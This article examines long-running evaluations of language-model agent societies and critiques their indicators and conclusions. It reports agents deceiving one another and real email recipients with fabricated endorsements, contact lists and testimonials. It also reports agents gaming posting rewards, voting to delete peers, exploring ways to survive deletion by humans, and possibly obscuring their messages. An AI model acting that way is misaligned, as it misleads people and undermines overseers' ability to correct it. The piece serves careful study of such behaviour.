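# Evaluating language-model agents over weeks, and how evaluation shapes later systems

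## What counts as a long-horizon evaluation, and why run one?

A long-horizon evaluation of language-model agents runs the same agents continuously, with memory, over days, weeks or a long simulated period, while software records what they do. Most tests of language models are much shorter. A typical benchmark gives a model one bounded task, such as fixing a bug in a program, scores the result, and starts the next task from a blank state. In a long-horizon evaluation, the state carries over, so what an agent does on Monday affects the situation that it and any other agents in the test face on Thursday.

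A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it takes many actions towards a goal. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines such systems as models that reason, act and interact. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, passes the model's output to tools (a browser, a messaging system, a game), returns the result and calls the model again. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold also keeps a record of past events outside the model and puts selected parts of it into each new prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. If an agent behaves differently in its second week, the cause is the text the model receives or the randomness in how it picks words.

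A run is one complete execution of an evaluation from its starting state. Fifty agents that share a world are all part of one run, because each agent's behaviour depends on the others. An indicator is a number that evaluators compute from a run's logs and use as a proxy for some property of the agents or their society. For example, the share of proposals that pass can be a proxy for consensus.

Researchers mostly use these evaluations to study social behaviour: cooperation, deception, norms, voting, trade, and the spread of beliefs from one agent to another. They use verbs like "believe" and "invite" as shorthand for what an agent outputs, without making a claim about what, if anything, goes on inside it. An agent "believes" that there is a party on Friday if it says so when an experimenter asks, and "invites" someone if it outputs a message containing an invitation.

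### From Smallville to Project Sid

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues describe Smallville, a simulated town with 25 agents, all running on the model that then powered ChatGPT. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography. The scaffold then recorded everything the agent did or noticed as plain sentences in a list called the memory stream. Before an action, it scored the entries for recency, importance (which the model rated from 1 to 10) and relevance to the current situation, and put the entries with the highest total scores into the prompt. Two or three times per game day, it also had the model draw general conclusions from recent entries and added these to the stream as new memories.

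The researchers told one agent, Sam, that he was running for mayor and another, Isabella, that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. They let the town run for two game days without intervening, then interviewed everyone. Eight agents said they knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen about the party, and the researchers traced each claim to a conversation in the agent's memory stream. Five of the twelve agents Isabella had invited came to the party. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

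A year later, the company Altera tried the idea on a larger scale in the video game Minecraft. Most of the societies in *Project Sid* (2024) had 30 to 50 agents and ran for between 20 minutes and a little over four hours (12 days in the game). One experiment gave 25 agents a tax law, a vote on amending it halfway through, and three "influencers" who argued for or against taxation. Before the vote, the agents handed over about 20% of their goods, as the law required, whichever side the influencers took. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended law lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the experimenters kept the law the same regardless of the vote, payments did not change. This suggests the influencers affected payments almost entirely by changing the law, rather than by persuading agents directly.

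The largest run that Altera analysed had 500 agents, including 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. (Altera also tried more than 1,000 agents, but the game server could not keep up.) The number of converts rose steadily for over two hours, but this is weaker evidence of conversion than it seems. Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that used either term to mock the priests would have counted. Agents could not move back down the scale afterwards, so the total could not fall.

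Deception is also hard to identify from a log. *Project Sid* describes a hypothetical agent with separate modules for talking and acting. When the agent is asked for a pickaxe, the talking module outputs "Sure thing!" while the acting module sends the agent off to explore. An indicator that counted broken promises would record this as a lie, even though the scaffold had only failed to connect the two outputs.

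In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) complain more generally that the well-known findings about freely interacting agents come from single runs. That criticism is fair for Smallville and the Pastafarians, but less fair for the tax experiment, for which Altera ran four simulations per condition.

Both projects were short by later standards. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days in *Emergence World*. AI Village has had agents work on the open internet in public view. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for agents, as the largest publicly accessible platform of its kind on which agents persist.

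### Four things called "horizon"

Simulated time can run slower or faster than real time, which makes it hard to say which of these evaluations was the longest. Smallville simulated two days, which took several real days to run and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. Project Sid simulated 12 days in four hours. In Emergence World, simulated and real time match because the simulated clock follows New York time.

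Neither clock measures the number of actions an agent takes, and a 20-minute run in one world can include as many as nearly three days in another. In the worlds that Alisch and colleagues ran, an agent wakes when a message arrives or after 30 minutes without activity, so an agent that receives no messages wakes about 130 times in 65 hours. In Project Sid's experiments on division of labour, agents set themselves a new social goal every 5 to 10 seconds, which makes 120 to 240 goals in a 20-minute run.

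*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known use of "horizon", the 50% time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an agent, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by human time rather than the agent's running time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

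A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and that a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up. An agent with a horizon of many hours may therefore never have run for nearly that long. Conversely, an agent can chat and vote in a simulated town for two weeks without doing anything that would take a person ten minutes. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted the original plot.

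The other three senses are the relevant ones for long-horizon evaluations of social behaviour, and which matters most depends on why one wants a long run.

### Exposure: more chances for a rare fault

Suppose that an agent makes some serious mistake, such as deleting a file it should have kept, once in 1,000 actions on average. If every action carries the same probability *p* of the fault, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one fault in *n* actions is

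1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the probability *p* of a fault on each action is 0.001, a test of 50 actions has a 4.9% chance of revealing the fault. A test of 10,000 actions has a 99.995% chance, and the fault will occur about ten times on average.

This is a reason to do more testing, but not to do it continuously. People who point to agents that failed in week two often miss this distinction. The formula doesn't require the 10,000 actions to be consecutive. Two hundred separate tests of 50 actions give the same probability, and sixty are enough for 95%. Separate tests can also run in parallel. METR launches about 1,000 runs to evaluate a single model and estimates that they could in theory finish in about a day, although repairs and checking extend the whole process to a week or two.

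The calculation rests on two shaky assumptions. One is that the fault is equally likely in every situation. METR found that success was uneven across tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a fault depends on the situation in the same way, two hundred short tests that never include that situation will never show the fault. A long run in a varied world might include it, but so might a better choice of short tests.

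The other assumption is that the error rate stays constant, so that action 9,000 is no riskier than action 9. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps, at least for models that answer without first reasoning at length. One model in its reasoning mode was about as accurate at turn 100 as it had been earlier. Where the rate rises, even many short tests will underestimate it, because none reaches the later steps.

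### Drift: a different agent by the end

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour during a run that comes from accumulated memory or from other agents, while the model's weights stay the same. Smallville already had mild cases of both kinds. Many agents at first went to the café for lunch, but as some of them learned of more places, they began to lunch at the bar, which the designers had meant for the evening. Isabella rarely turned down other agents' suggestions for her party, even those that had little to do with her, such as a Shakespeare reading. When the researchers later asked her whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

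These are anecdotes, but Alisch and colleagues tested the influence of memory by experiment. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona (the fixed description in its prompt) to a world of fifty ordinary agents, then swapped memories between copies of that agent and of the others while leaving the personas in place. Receiving another agent's memory moved an agent's scores on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping the personas instead had slightly less effect. When they restarted a world after such a swap, the recipient behaved like the donor from its next turn.

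The experiment is good evidence that the text in an agent's memory can compete with its instructions, but weaker evidence about how far agents drift in an ordinary run. All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, in one world and on one model, and a memory written by an authoritarian persona contains some of that persona. The authoritarian agent, with its own memory, still scored far from its neighbours at checkpoint after checkpoint, so its persona persisted despite their company.

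Irreversible events also change a run, first by altering the agents' circumstances. An agent may spend the last of a shared resource, or a majority may vote to delete another agent, as the rules of Emergence World allow. The remaining agents then have to continue under the new conditions. A test that restarts from a fresh state can include the vote, but it ends before the consequences develop.

Short tests can find drift if the agents taking them have memories from a long run. At intervals, Alisch and colleagues froze a copy of each agent, memory included, and gave the copy a battery of questions outside the world so that the questions could not disturb the run. This method still requires a long run, because the memories came from a world that had been running for up to 65 hours. An evaluator could instead write an artificial history and load it into a fresh agent, which takes far fewer resources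 but covers only the histories that the evaluator thought of.

A fault late in a long run may therefore be a rare one that would have occurred eventually anyway, or it may result from the agent's earlier experience. One way to find out is to put many fresh copies of the agent into the same situation, along with copies that have the accumulated memory. If both commit the fault about equally often, the long run just gave a rare fault more chances to occur. If the fresh copies hardly ever commit it, the agent's history is the more likely cause.

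Whatever the cause, the agent's developer will probably want to fix it by choosing a different model, writing a new prompt or training the model further. Plaat and colleagues include the outcomes of social simulations among the possible sources of training data for later models. When developers use results in these ways, an evaluation can change the agents it later measures. A better score next time may then mean that the agents behave better in general, or that they have become better at this particular test.

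## How is a simulated society of agents measured?

Evaluators who run agents for two weeks log tens of thousands of actions and have to decide what to count. Akkil and colleagues at the startup Emergence AI documented these choices unusually well for Emergence World, their study of five simulated towns. They published the prompts, the definition of each indicator and detailed results, so readers can check many of the numbers against one another. Some of the numbers don't match, and the most widely reported finding rests on three actions by one agent.

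### Five copies of one town

Akkil and colleagues set up five copies of a town, each with ten agents. In four of the towns, a single model ran all ten agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed world, Gemini and Grok ran three agents each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two each. They chose these models partly for their cost, so the results don't cover any company's best model. The names, roles, starting resources, rules, weather and news were the same in every town. They ran each version several times but report one representative run of each, so every figure below comes from a single run.

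The town has more than 40 places, and an agent's location limits what it can do. It has to be at the town hall to vote, at the library to do research and at the police station to file a complaint. The software blocks tool calls made from the wrong place. Of the more than 120 tools, about 30 are always available, and the rest depend on the place, the situation or another agent's consent. Agents can also write new tools and ask the others to approve them.

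At the start of each turn, the scaffold assembles a new prompt containing the time, the weather, the other agents' locations, the agent's role and personality, and text from three memory systems: a timestamped record of events, a diary in which the agent summarises its own experience, and a list of its relationships with the others. The prompt also shows four "needs" (knowledge, self-care, energy and influence), each on a scale from 0 to 100. Energy falls constantly, and an agent dies when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, of which each agent starts with three. Agents can earn more by pitching their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant.

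Agents govern the town by voting on proposals. A proposal can change the constitution, register a tool, create a new agent or delete an existing one, and it passes once 70% of all agents support it. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. The town hall administrator, a separate language model that the residents cannot see, then carries out the decision.

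The model is almost the only thing that differs between the towns, but one line of the prompt tells each agent which model it runs on, so that name differs too. An agent told that it is Claude might behave the way texts describe Claude. The effect is probably small, but removing the line would have had no downside.

The 15 days were real days, because the town's clock follows New York time, though Akkil and colleagues call them simulated time in one place. The daily counts span 17 dates, from 29 March to 14 April, so the logs cover slightly more than 15 days.

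The crime count depends on the rules in the agents' prompts. Every prompt states that violence is criminal and theft illegal, but the statement about violence directly follows a list of ways to restore influence that includes punching and intimidating other agents. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme crime, to be used only if the agent's character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some roles also encourage crime. The "conflict mediator" is told to create real stakes through means that include physical confrontations, and the "intel specialist" is told to take what it can.

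The designers did this on purpose to give the agents moral dilemmas, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A model that commits many crimes may be more willing to do harm, or it may only be playing its assigned character more literally, and the number of crimes isn't enough to tell which.

### Eleven indicators

Akkil and colleagues describe their scorecard, the Agent World Indicators, as deliberately partial. Three of the eleven indicators concern survival and safety: how many agents are alive at the end (including any new ones), how many punches, thefts and arsons succeeded, and how many "soft violations", such as lies or bought votes, agents committed through ordinary speech. Two concern government: the share of votes in favour of proposals, and the number of new articles in the constitution. Four concern activity: the share of buildings that at least three agents visited, the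 share of standard tools that at least three agents used, the number of blog and billboard posts, and the number of tools that agents added. The last two describe the town's social ties and its economy.

All of these measures come from the logs, so they can't reveal a change that an agent has had no occasion to act on. The tests that Alisch and colleagues gave to frozen copies of their agents can reveal such changes.

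Social ties have three separate scores. Agents label their relationships with a tool that offers 20 types, such as "collaborator", "rival" and "best friend". A's label for B and B's label for A count separately, so ten agents form 10 × 9 = 90 directed pairs, and the first score is

bonds = (directed pairs ever labelled) / 90.

Agents in the Gemini world labelled 43 pairs, giving it the highest score, 0.48. Akkil and colleagues treat a score above 0.40 as a sign of a well-connected society. But a rival counts as much as a best friend, so a town full of enemies would also exceed 0.40. The score also includes every pair ever labelled, so it cannot fall, and neither can Altera's count of converts in Project Sid.

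The second score, richness, is the share of the 20 types in use. The third is Simpson's D, a measure of diversity:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of labels that belong to type *i*. It equals the probability that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, are of different types. If all labels are "collaborator", D is 0. If half are "collaborator" and half are "rival", it is 0.5. The agents in the Claude world used only five types, so their score could not have exceeded 0.8, and it was 0.65. Those in the mixed world used twelve and scored 0.81.

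For the economy, the team measured how many credits agents voluntarily gave each other per day and how unequally the credits were spread at the end. The measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which in its usual form is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where xᵢ is the number of credits agent *i* holds, *n* is the number of surviving agents and x̄ is their average holding. If everyone has the same amount, G is 0. If one agent has everything, G is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten agents but only 0.67 for three.

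The mixed world had the highest Gini coefficient, 0.59, against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.48 for Claude, but it had only three survivors. Akkil and colleagues warn that the figure is unstable in such small groups. For example, three agents with 0, 1 and 8 credits would have a Gini of 0.59, and if the richest gave the poorest two credits, it would drop to 0.37. The measure therefore gives very little basis for ranking the mixed world against the other two.

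Some indicators also come with a range that counts as good. For voting, Akkil and colleagues call 55% to 85% of votes in favour the "healthy band". They interpret a lower share as gridlock and a higher share as rubber-stamping. This is reasonable, since a town that approves everything probably isn't debating much, but they don't derive the two limits from any data. An average can also hide a lack of disagreement. If agents pass seven proposals unanimously and reject three unanimously, approval is 70%, in the middle of the healthy band, even though the agents agreed on every vote.

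Several indicators partly measure whether agents obey the prompt. Akkil and colleagues describe blog and billboard posts as voluntary writing, but posting restores an agent's influence, and the constitution requires agents to use the billboard and vote. The designers expected agents to exploit the reward for blogging, so they added a hidden language model that rejects low-effort posts.

### What happened in the five worlds

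The table combines results from the paper with the crime totals that Akkil and colleagues gave in the company's announcement.

| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 352 | 183 | 2 |
| Votes in favour | 98% | 55–85% | near 55% | high, few votes | no votes |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
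| Buildings visited by three or more agents | 88% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 24% |
| Standard tools used by three or more agents | 73% | 77% | 82% | 56% | 21% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 | 18 | 12 |
| New tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The number of crimes in these worlds had little relation to whether the agents survived. Every agent survived in the Gemini world, which had the most crimes. The GPT-5-mini world had only two crimes, but all its agents died within a week because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive.

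The Grok world ended after about four days. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* (2026), a Bosnian news report, describes a spiral of violence and revenge, and breaks the 183 crimes down into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. Agents in Emergence World can't die from a punch, only from running out of energy or being deleted by a vote of the other agents. Theft could have contributed to the deaths, because a thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and agents need credits to recharge. The Grok agents may also have simply neglected their energy, as the GPT-5-mini agents did, and we can't tell from the crime totals alone what caused the deaths.

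Totals also depend on how long a world lasts. The Gemini world had 683 crimes and the Grok world 183, but both had about 46 a day. Counts of posts, new articles and visits to buildings also stop growing when the agents die, so a low score on these in the Grok or GPT-5-mini world partly counts survival a second time.

Akkil and colleagues also label each world: stability for Claude, shared hallucination for Gemini, complexity for the mixed world, collapse for Grok and dysfunction for GPT-5-mini. Shared hallucination here means that the agents kept up elaborate stories with no basis in the state of the world. By the team's criteria, a world collapses when fewer than half of its original agents are still operating. Three worlds meet that definition, but only Grok's is labelled a collapse. The criteria for dysfunction require an intact population, but every GPT-5-mini agent died. The team concludes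 that outcomes cluster around a few distinct types instead of lying along a scale, but each of the five worlds has a different label, so the labels show no clusters.

Even a database record can mislead, as one episode in the mixed world shows. The agents voted to create a new resident called Lux. The administrator marked the decision as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Two of the survivors, Kade and Lovely, later published a letter of welcome. The population indicator correctly counted no new agent, but Akkil and colleagues list an agent's claim about Lux as a confirmed case of misinformation. If the agent made the claim after the town hall had recorded Lux's creation, it was repeating what the official record implied.

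### When the indicators disagree

The Claude world has the best record on survival, crime and new laws. Its agents also approved nearly everything and produced the most confirmed deceptions.

The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, despite a prompt instruction not to "simply vote 'for' everything". On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public claims must be testable. The voting procedure may have hidden some opposition. A proposal passes automatically once it has six votes besides the proposer's, and the agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. If that average excludes the proposers' automatic votes, voting probably tended to end once a proposal had enough support, so up to three agents never voted on it.

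This can't explain the 98% by itself. Suppose that three of the nine other agents opposed every proposal and that everyone voted in random order. On average, about 2.6 votes against would precede the sixth vote in favour, and approval would be about 70%. So either there was very little opposition, or the opponents tended to vote late or not at all. The indicator does not distinguish agreement from abstention, a difference that matters a great deal in judging whether the agents deliberated.

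The other worlds are harder to place because the paper and the announcement differ. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues put the mixed world near the boundary with gridlock and describe approval in the Grok world as high, but in the announcement they place both worlds inside the healthy band.

In most of the deceptions in the Claude world, an agent tells several others that it has no credits left, is about to shut down and needs one credit, when the ledger shows that it has credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that classifies logged behaviour, to find possible lies. They counted only those they could confirm from the ledger or other records, which left 18 cases in the Claude world. They excluded 11 more in which agents spread false claims as part of experiments that the agents had announced within the town.

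It is unclear whether the rules prohibited lying. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but they define soft violations as acts that break no explicit rule. The constitution's five original articles require evidence for claims of progress or discovery, but none forbids lying in general.

Repeated counting and differences in running time also make the ranking less reliable. A lie that an agent sends to five others counts five times, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 flagged actions in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The Claude world also ran for the whole period with all its agents alive, and its 18 confirmed cases give a daily rate close to that of the Grok world, which had four in four days.

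The judge flagged nothing in the Claude world on the first nine dates, and all 29 actions came on the last eight. A seven-day test would therefore have found neither crime nor deception among the Claude agents. If six episodes fell on random dates, all six would land in those last eight about 1% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it uses a cut-off chosen after seeing the data and because one agent's trick may have inspired another's. Still, the timing suggests that something in the town changed, and it is the study's best evidence for running a world for more than a week.

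This is also hard to reconcile with another of the study's conclusions, that a world's course is essentially fixed within the first week. That may be true of crime, since the worlds separated early on that measure, but it wasn't true of deception in the Claude world. In the mixed world, too, the crime curve kept climbing steeply until 8 April, the eleventh date in the log, and Akkil and colleagues connect its levelling off with the deaths of seven agents.

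### Did the Claude agents turn coercive?

The study's best-known claim, which Akkil and colleagues made in the announcement, is that Claude-based agents were peaceful among themselves but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" once they lived with other models. Donmez (2026) reported this for the Anadolu news agency, in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, as "theft, coercion, and other misconduct". The paper's term for this is normative drift, which means that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its model and partly on the norms of the agents around it.

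The paper also breaks down violations in the mixed world by agent. The last column is the total of the other three.

| Agent | Model | Violence | Thefts | Arsons | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flora | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 |
| Mira | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 |
| Blackbox | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Kade | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Anchor | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
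| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's first column of numbers, "Viol.", must mean violence rather than all violations, because the paper's total of 237 is the sum of all three columns. The column also includes intimidation, which was Kade's only entry there. The study's definition of crime excludes intimidation, so by that definition Kade committed two crimes.

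The announcement also disagrees with the table, giving 352 crimes for this world instead of 237. An appendix to the paper lists 56 arsons by Flora, twice as many as the table, but the extra 28 would only raise the total to 265. The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but Flora and Mira probably committed most of the violations, since the table attributes 216 of the 237 (91%) to them.

The two Claude-backed agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three, out of 4,122 actions, in one episode on the tenth day. By then, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade confronted Flora with a list of the fires, which the log records as intimidation, and then stole from Flora twice. Lovely, the other Claude-backed agent, committed no violations in about 4,000 actions, which included laying bricks for a monument to the town's dead.

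Three violations are too few to show that Kade's underlying tendency changed. Kade took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world without a violation, but there would be a 26% chance of that even if its violation rate were the same as in the mixed world, 3 in 4,122. The other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no crimes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Kade's three violations were all part of one quarrel, so they are closer to one event than to three.

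A more likely explanation is that nobody in the Claude world burned down Kade's house. Agents can react to provocation without adopting anyone's norms. If Kade had picked up the Gemini agents' habits, one would expect some violations against bystanders or after the quarrel ended, but there were none. To test whether the ten days of history mattered, researchers could give fresh copies of the Claude agents the same burned house and no other memories of the town. If they retaliated about as often, the situation would explain the behaviour.

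Kade's retaliation is still drift in the broad sense, since other agents caused the change in behaviour. But it is little evidence that Kade adopted their norms.

Grok provides a better case for the influence of company. Grok-backed agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and in 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's rate went from 5.3% to 4.2%, and GPT-5-mini's from 0.4% to 0.5%. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's tenfold drop to the restraining effect of a "low-violation majority". (Elsewhere they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". Their table supports the first description, since eight of the ten agents committed fewer than ten violations each.)

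The drop is large, but Grok's roles changed along with the models running the other agents. Its average in the all-Grok world covers all ten roles, while in the mixed world it ran only Blackbox, Anvil and Genome. Anchor and Flora, two of the three agents in the all-Grok world's first fights, ran on Gemini in the mixed world. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both worlds.

Even if the drop remains after that comparison, the agents' restraint may not come from shared norms. Violence in the Grok world came in chains, in which one agent punched another, the victim hit back, and a third joined in by stealing. When most of an agent's neighbours don't hit back, these chains end early and the agent has fewer occasions to fight.

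Akkil and colleagues also argue that violations depend on the model rather than the role, because Kade's rate was 0.07% with Claude in the mixed world and 3.6% with Grok in the Grok world. But this comparison changes both Kade's model and the other agents' models. Within the mixed world, the three agents on Gemini had rates of 7.8% (Flora), 3.1% (Mira) and 0.6% (Anchor, which was explicitly told to use physical confrontation). So the same model in the same world can behave differently, whether because of its role, its history or luck.

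The deception results suggest the opposite. The Claude world had the most confirmed cases, but in the mixed world the two Claude-backed agents had none, and Gemini-backed agents accounted for ten of the twelve cases there. If three violations show that the other agents corrupted Claude, then by the same reasoning these results show that they also made it more honest. Two agents in one world are weak evidence for either conclusion.

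Another piece of supposed evidence for normative drift is the shape of the mixed world's crime curve, which rose quickly and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some internal restraint. But according to their own announcement, seven of the ten agents died at about the time the curve flattened. Because dead agents commit no crimes, the deaths are the first explanation to consider.

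Press coverage of the other results was mostly accurate. In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, Angelo (2026) correctly reported for *Fortune* that only the Claude world kept both order and its whole population, though he mistook the total of 332 votes in that world for the number in favour. Reporters covered Claude's supposed turn to coercion by repeating a sentence from the company. The per-agent figures behind that sentence would have shown readers that one agent in two had retaliated against an arsonist on a single day.

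### A second season, with shocks

Emergence released results from a second study in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven towns that ran for 16 days. The researchers introduced phishing attacks, misinformation and other unexpected events. Agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to delete a fellow agent. When they had reason to believe that humans might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion.

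Planned shocks improve on the first design because experimenters can cause the same event in every town and compare the responses more directly. In the first study, whether anyone burned down an agent's house depended on who its neighbours were, so the agents faced different situations as well as having different models. Even with planned shocks, the towns have different histories by the time the event happens, and the more the towns differ at that point, the less reliable the comparison is.

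According to Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, the all-Grok town again ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. This is some evidence that the first collapse was not due to chance, but the repetition may have as much to do with how the game supplies energy as with anything general about Grok.

The researchers put more weight on a change in the agents' language. Actualno reports that agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while those on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than his team expected. That claim is much stronger than the observation that people found the messages hard to read. Colleagues who work together for two weeks also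 develop abbreviations and jargon, usually with no wish to hide anything. Showing concealment would require further evidence, such as agents writing plainly when they expect no human reader and obscurely when they expect one.

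## What does watching agents in real settings show?

Emergence World used measures chosen in advance. In other projects, evaluators give agents a goal in the real world, record what they do, and read the logs afterwards for anything notable. Like Emergence World, these are observational evaluations. The organisers run them to find out what systems do, and don't use the results to select or train models. Without a fixed score, evaluators can notice behaviour that nobody thought to measure, but they find it hard to say how common the behaviour is or what caused it.

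### AI Village

AI Digest, a project that tracks what current AI systems can do, has run AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and all the agents share a group chat. Every one to four weeks, the organisers post a new goal, such as raising money for charity or reducing global poverty. Almost every agent runs on a different model, because AI Digest adds the leading companies' new models as they come out.

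According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the scaffold prompts each agent every 40 actions to write down whatever it wants to keep, then starts a new session with those notes in the prompt. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from goal to goal, so some agents have histories of many months. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, argues in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that repeated shortening preserves an agent's conclusions but loses the doubts that went with them. For example, the notes can still include the fact that the agent checked something after every record of what it checked is gone.

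The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. By June 2026 it had more than 15 running for four hours a day, at about $10,000 a month. Kozobarich counts 27 agents running for eight hours a day, or 216 agent-hours a day, up from eight at the start. AI Digest's *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, from August 2026, also reports 27 agents, plus 11 in a side Village where people can join in.

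### The contact list

In May 2025, the goal for agents in the AI Village was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 told the others about a list of 93 contacts for the event, and they all believed it, though no such list existed. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each of them lost more than eight hours to this. That is about a sixth of the 48 hours that AI Digest's timeline gives for the goal. The agents eventually brought 23 people to a park in San Francisco.

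Tekofsky attributes the claim's spread to sycophantic agreement. That's possible, but an agent that hears about a contact list from a colleague has no particular reason to doubt it. People in an office would probably believe it too, until somebody asked to see the list. The logs are good evidence that the false belief spread, but much weaker evidence that sycophancy caused it.

Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, suggests that when o3 can't find data, it makes up a plausible placeholder, and later shortening of its memory removes the warning that the data is fake. When the organisers gave o3 a fresh memory and asked it to create a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. When they asked agents with fresh memories to create a personal website, o3 invented a person called Alex Doe. These copies had no history in the Village, so accumulated memory can't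 explain why they invented things, though it could still explain why o3 forgets that its data is fake. Tekofsky reports that o3 invented data and then forgot it was fake much more than the other agents did, but gives no counts.

### Three hundred emails

In autumn 2025, four Claude-based agents tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks. They were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, which they had built for the poverty goal, and a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails to charities and games journalists contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

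Tekofsky traced how one of the claims grew. The charity Heifer International turned the benefits tool down in separate replies to two agents. One of these agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. In later emails, the agents wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that Heifer had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1, which had received the other rejection and at first understood it correctly, eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

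Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof" in its notes, so forgetting doesn't explain what it did. The puzzle game emails also count against the idea that Sonnet 4.5's mistake was the root of the problem, because the agents made up testimonials from teachers and player counts there without any earlier mistaken report of an endorsement.

Tekofsky calls Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent so far, partly because it sent seven accurate emails. But she found that most of the Claude agents in the puzzle game campaign wrote between five and ten emails before they began to make false claims. Seven emails are therefore too few to show that Gemini would have stayed accurate over dozens. OpenAI's GPT-5 also sent only seven, but they included made-up endorsements, which are stronger evidence about GPT-5's honesty than seven accurate emails are about Gemini's.

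The emails raised the question of whether the agents were lying. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that her team had not noticed any case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. The team then reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning. In February 2026, Tekofsky reported that the review had found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intent to fabricate information and then did it. Some of these cases may have happened after November, but the review still suggests that months of casual watching can miss behaviour that a systematic search will find.

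Sixty-four in 109,000, or about one in 1,700, is how often the agents stated in their reasoning that they were making something up, as far as the summaries preserve such statements. A model that fabricates without saying so in its reasoning would score zero, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agents said false things. If most of the 300 emails contained false claims, those emails alone outnumber the 64 cases by more than two to one, and Tekofsky found no stated intent to deceive behind them.

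### Running a goal again without the chat

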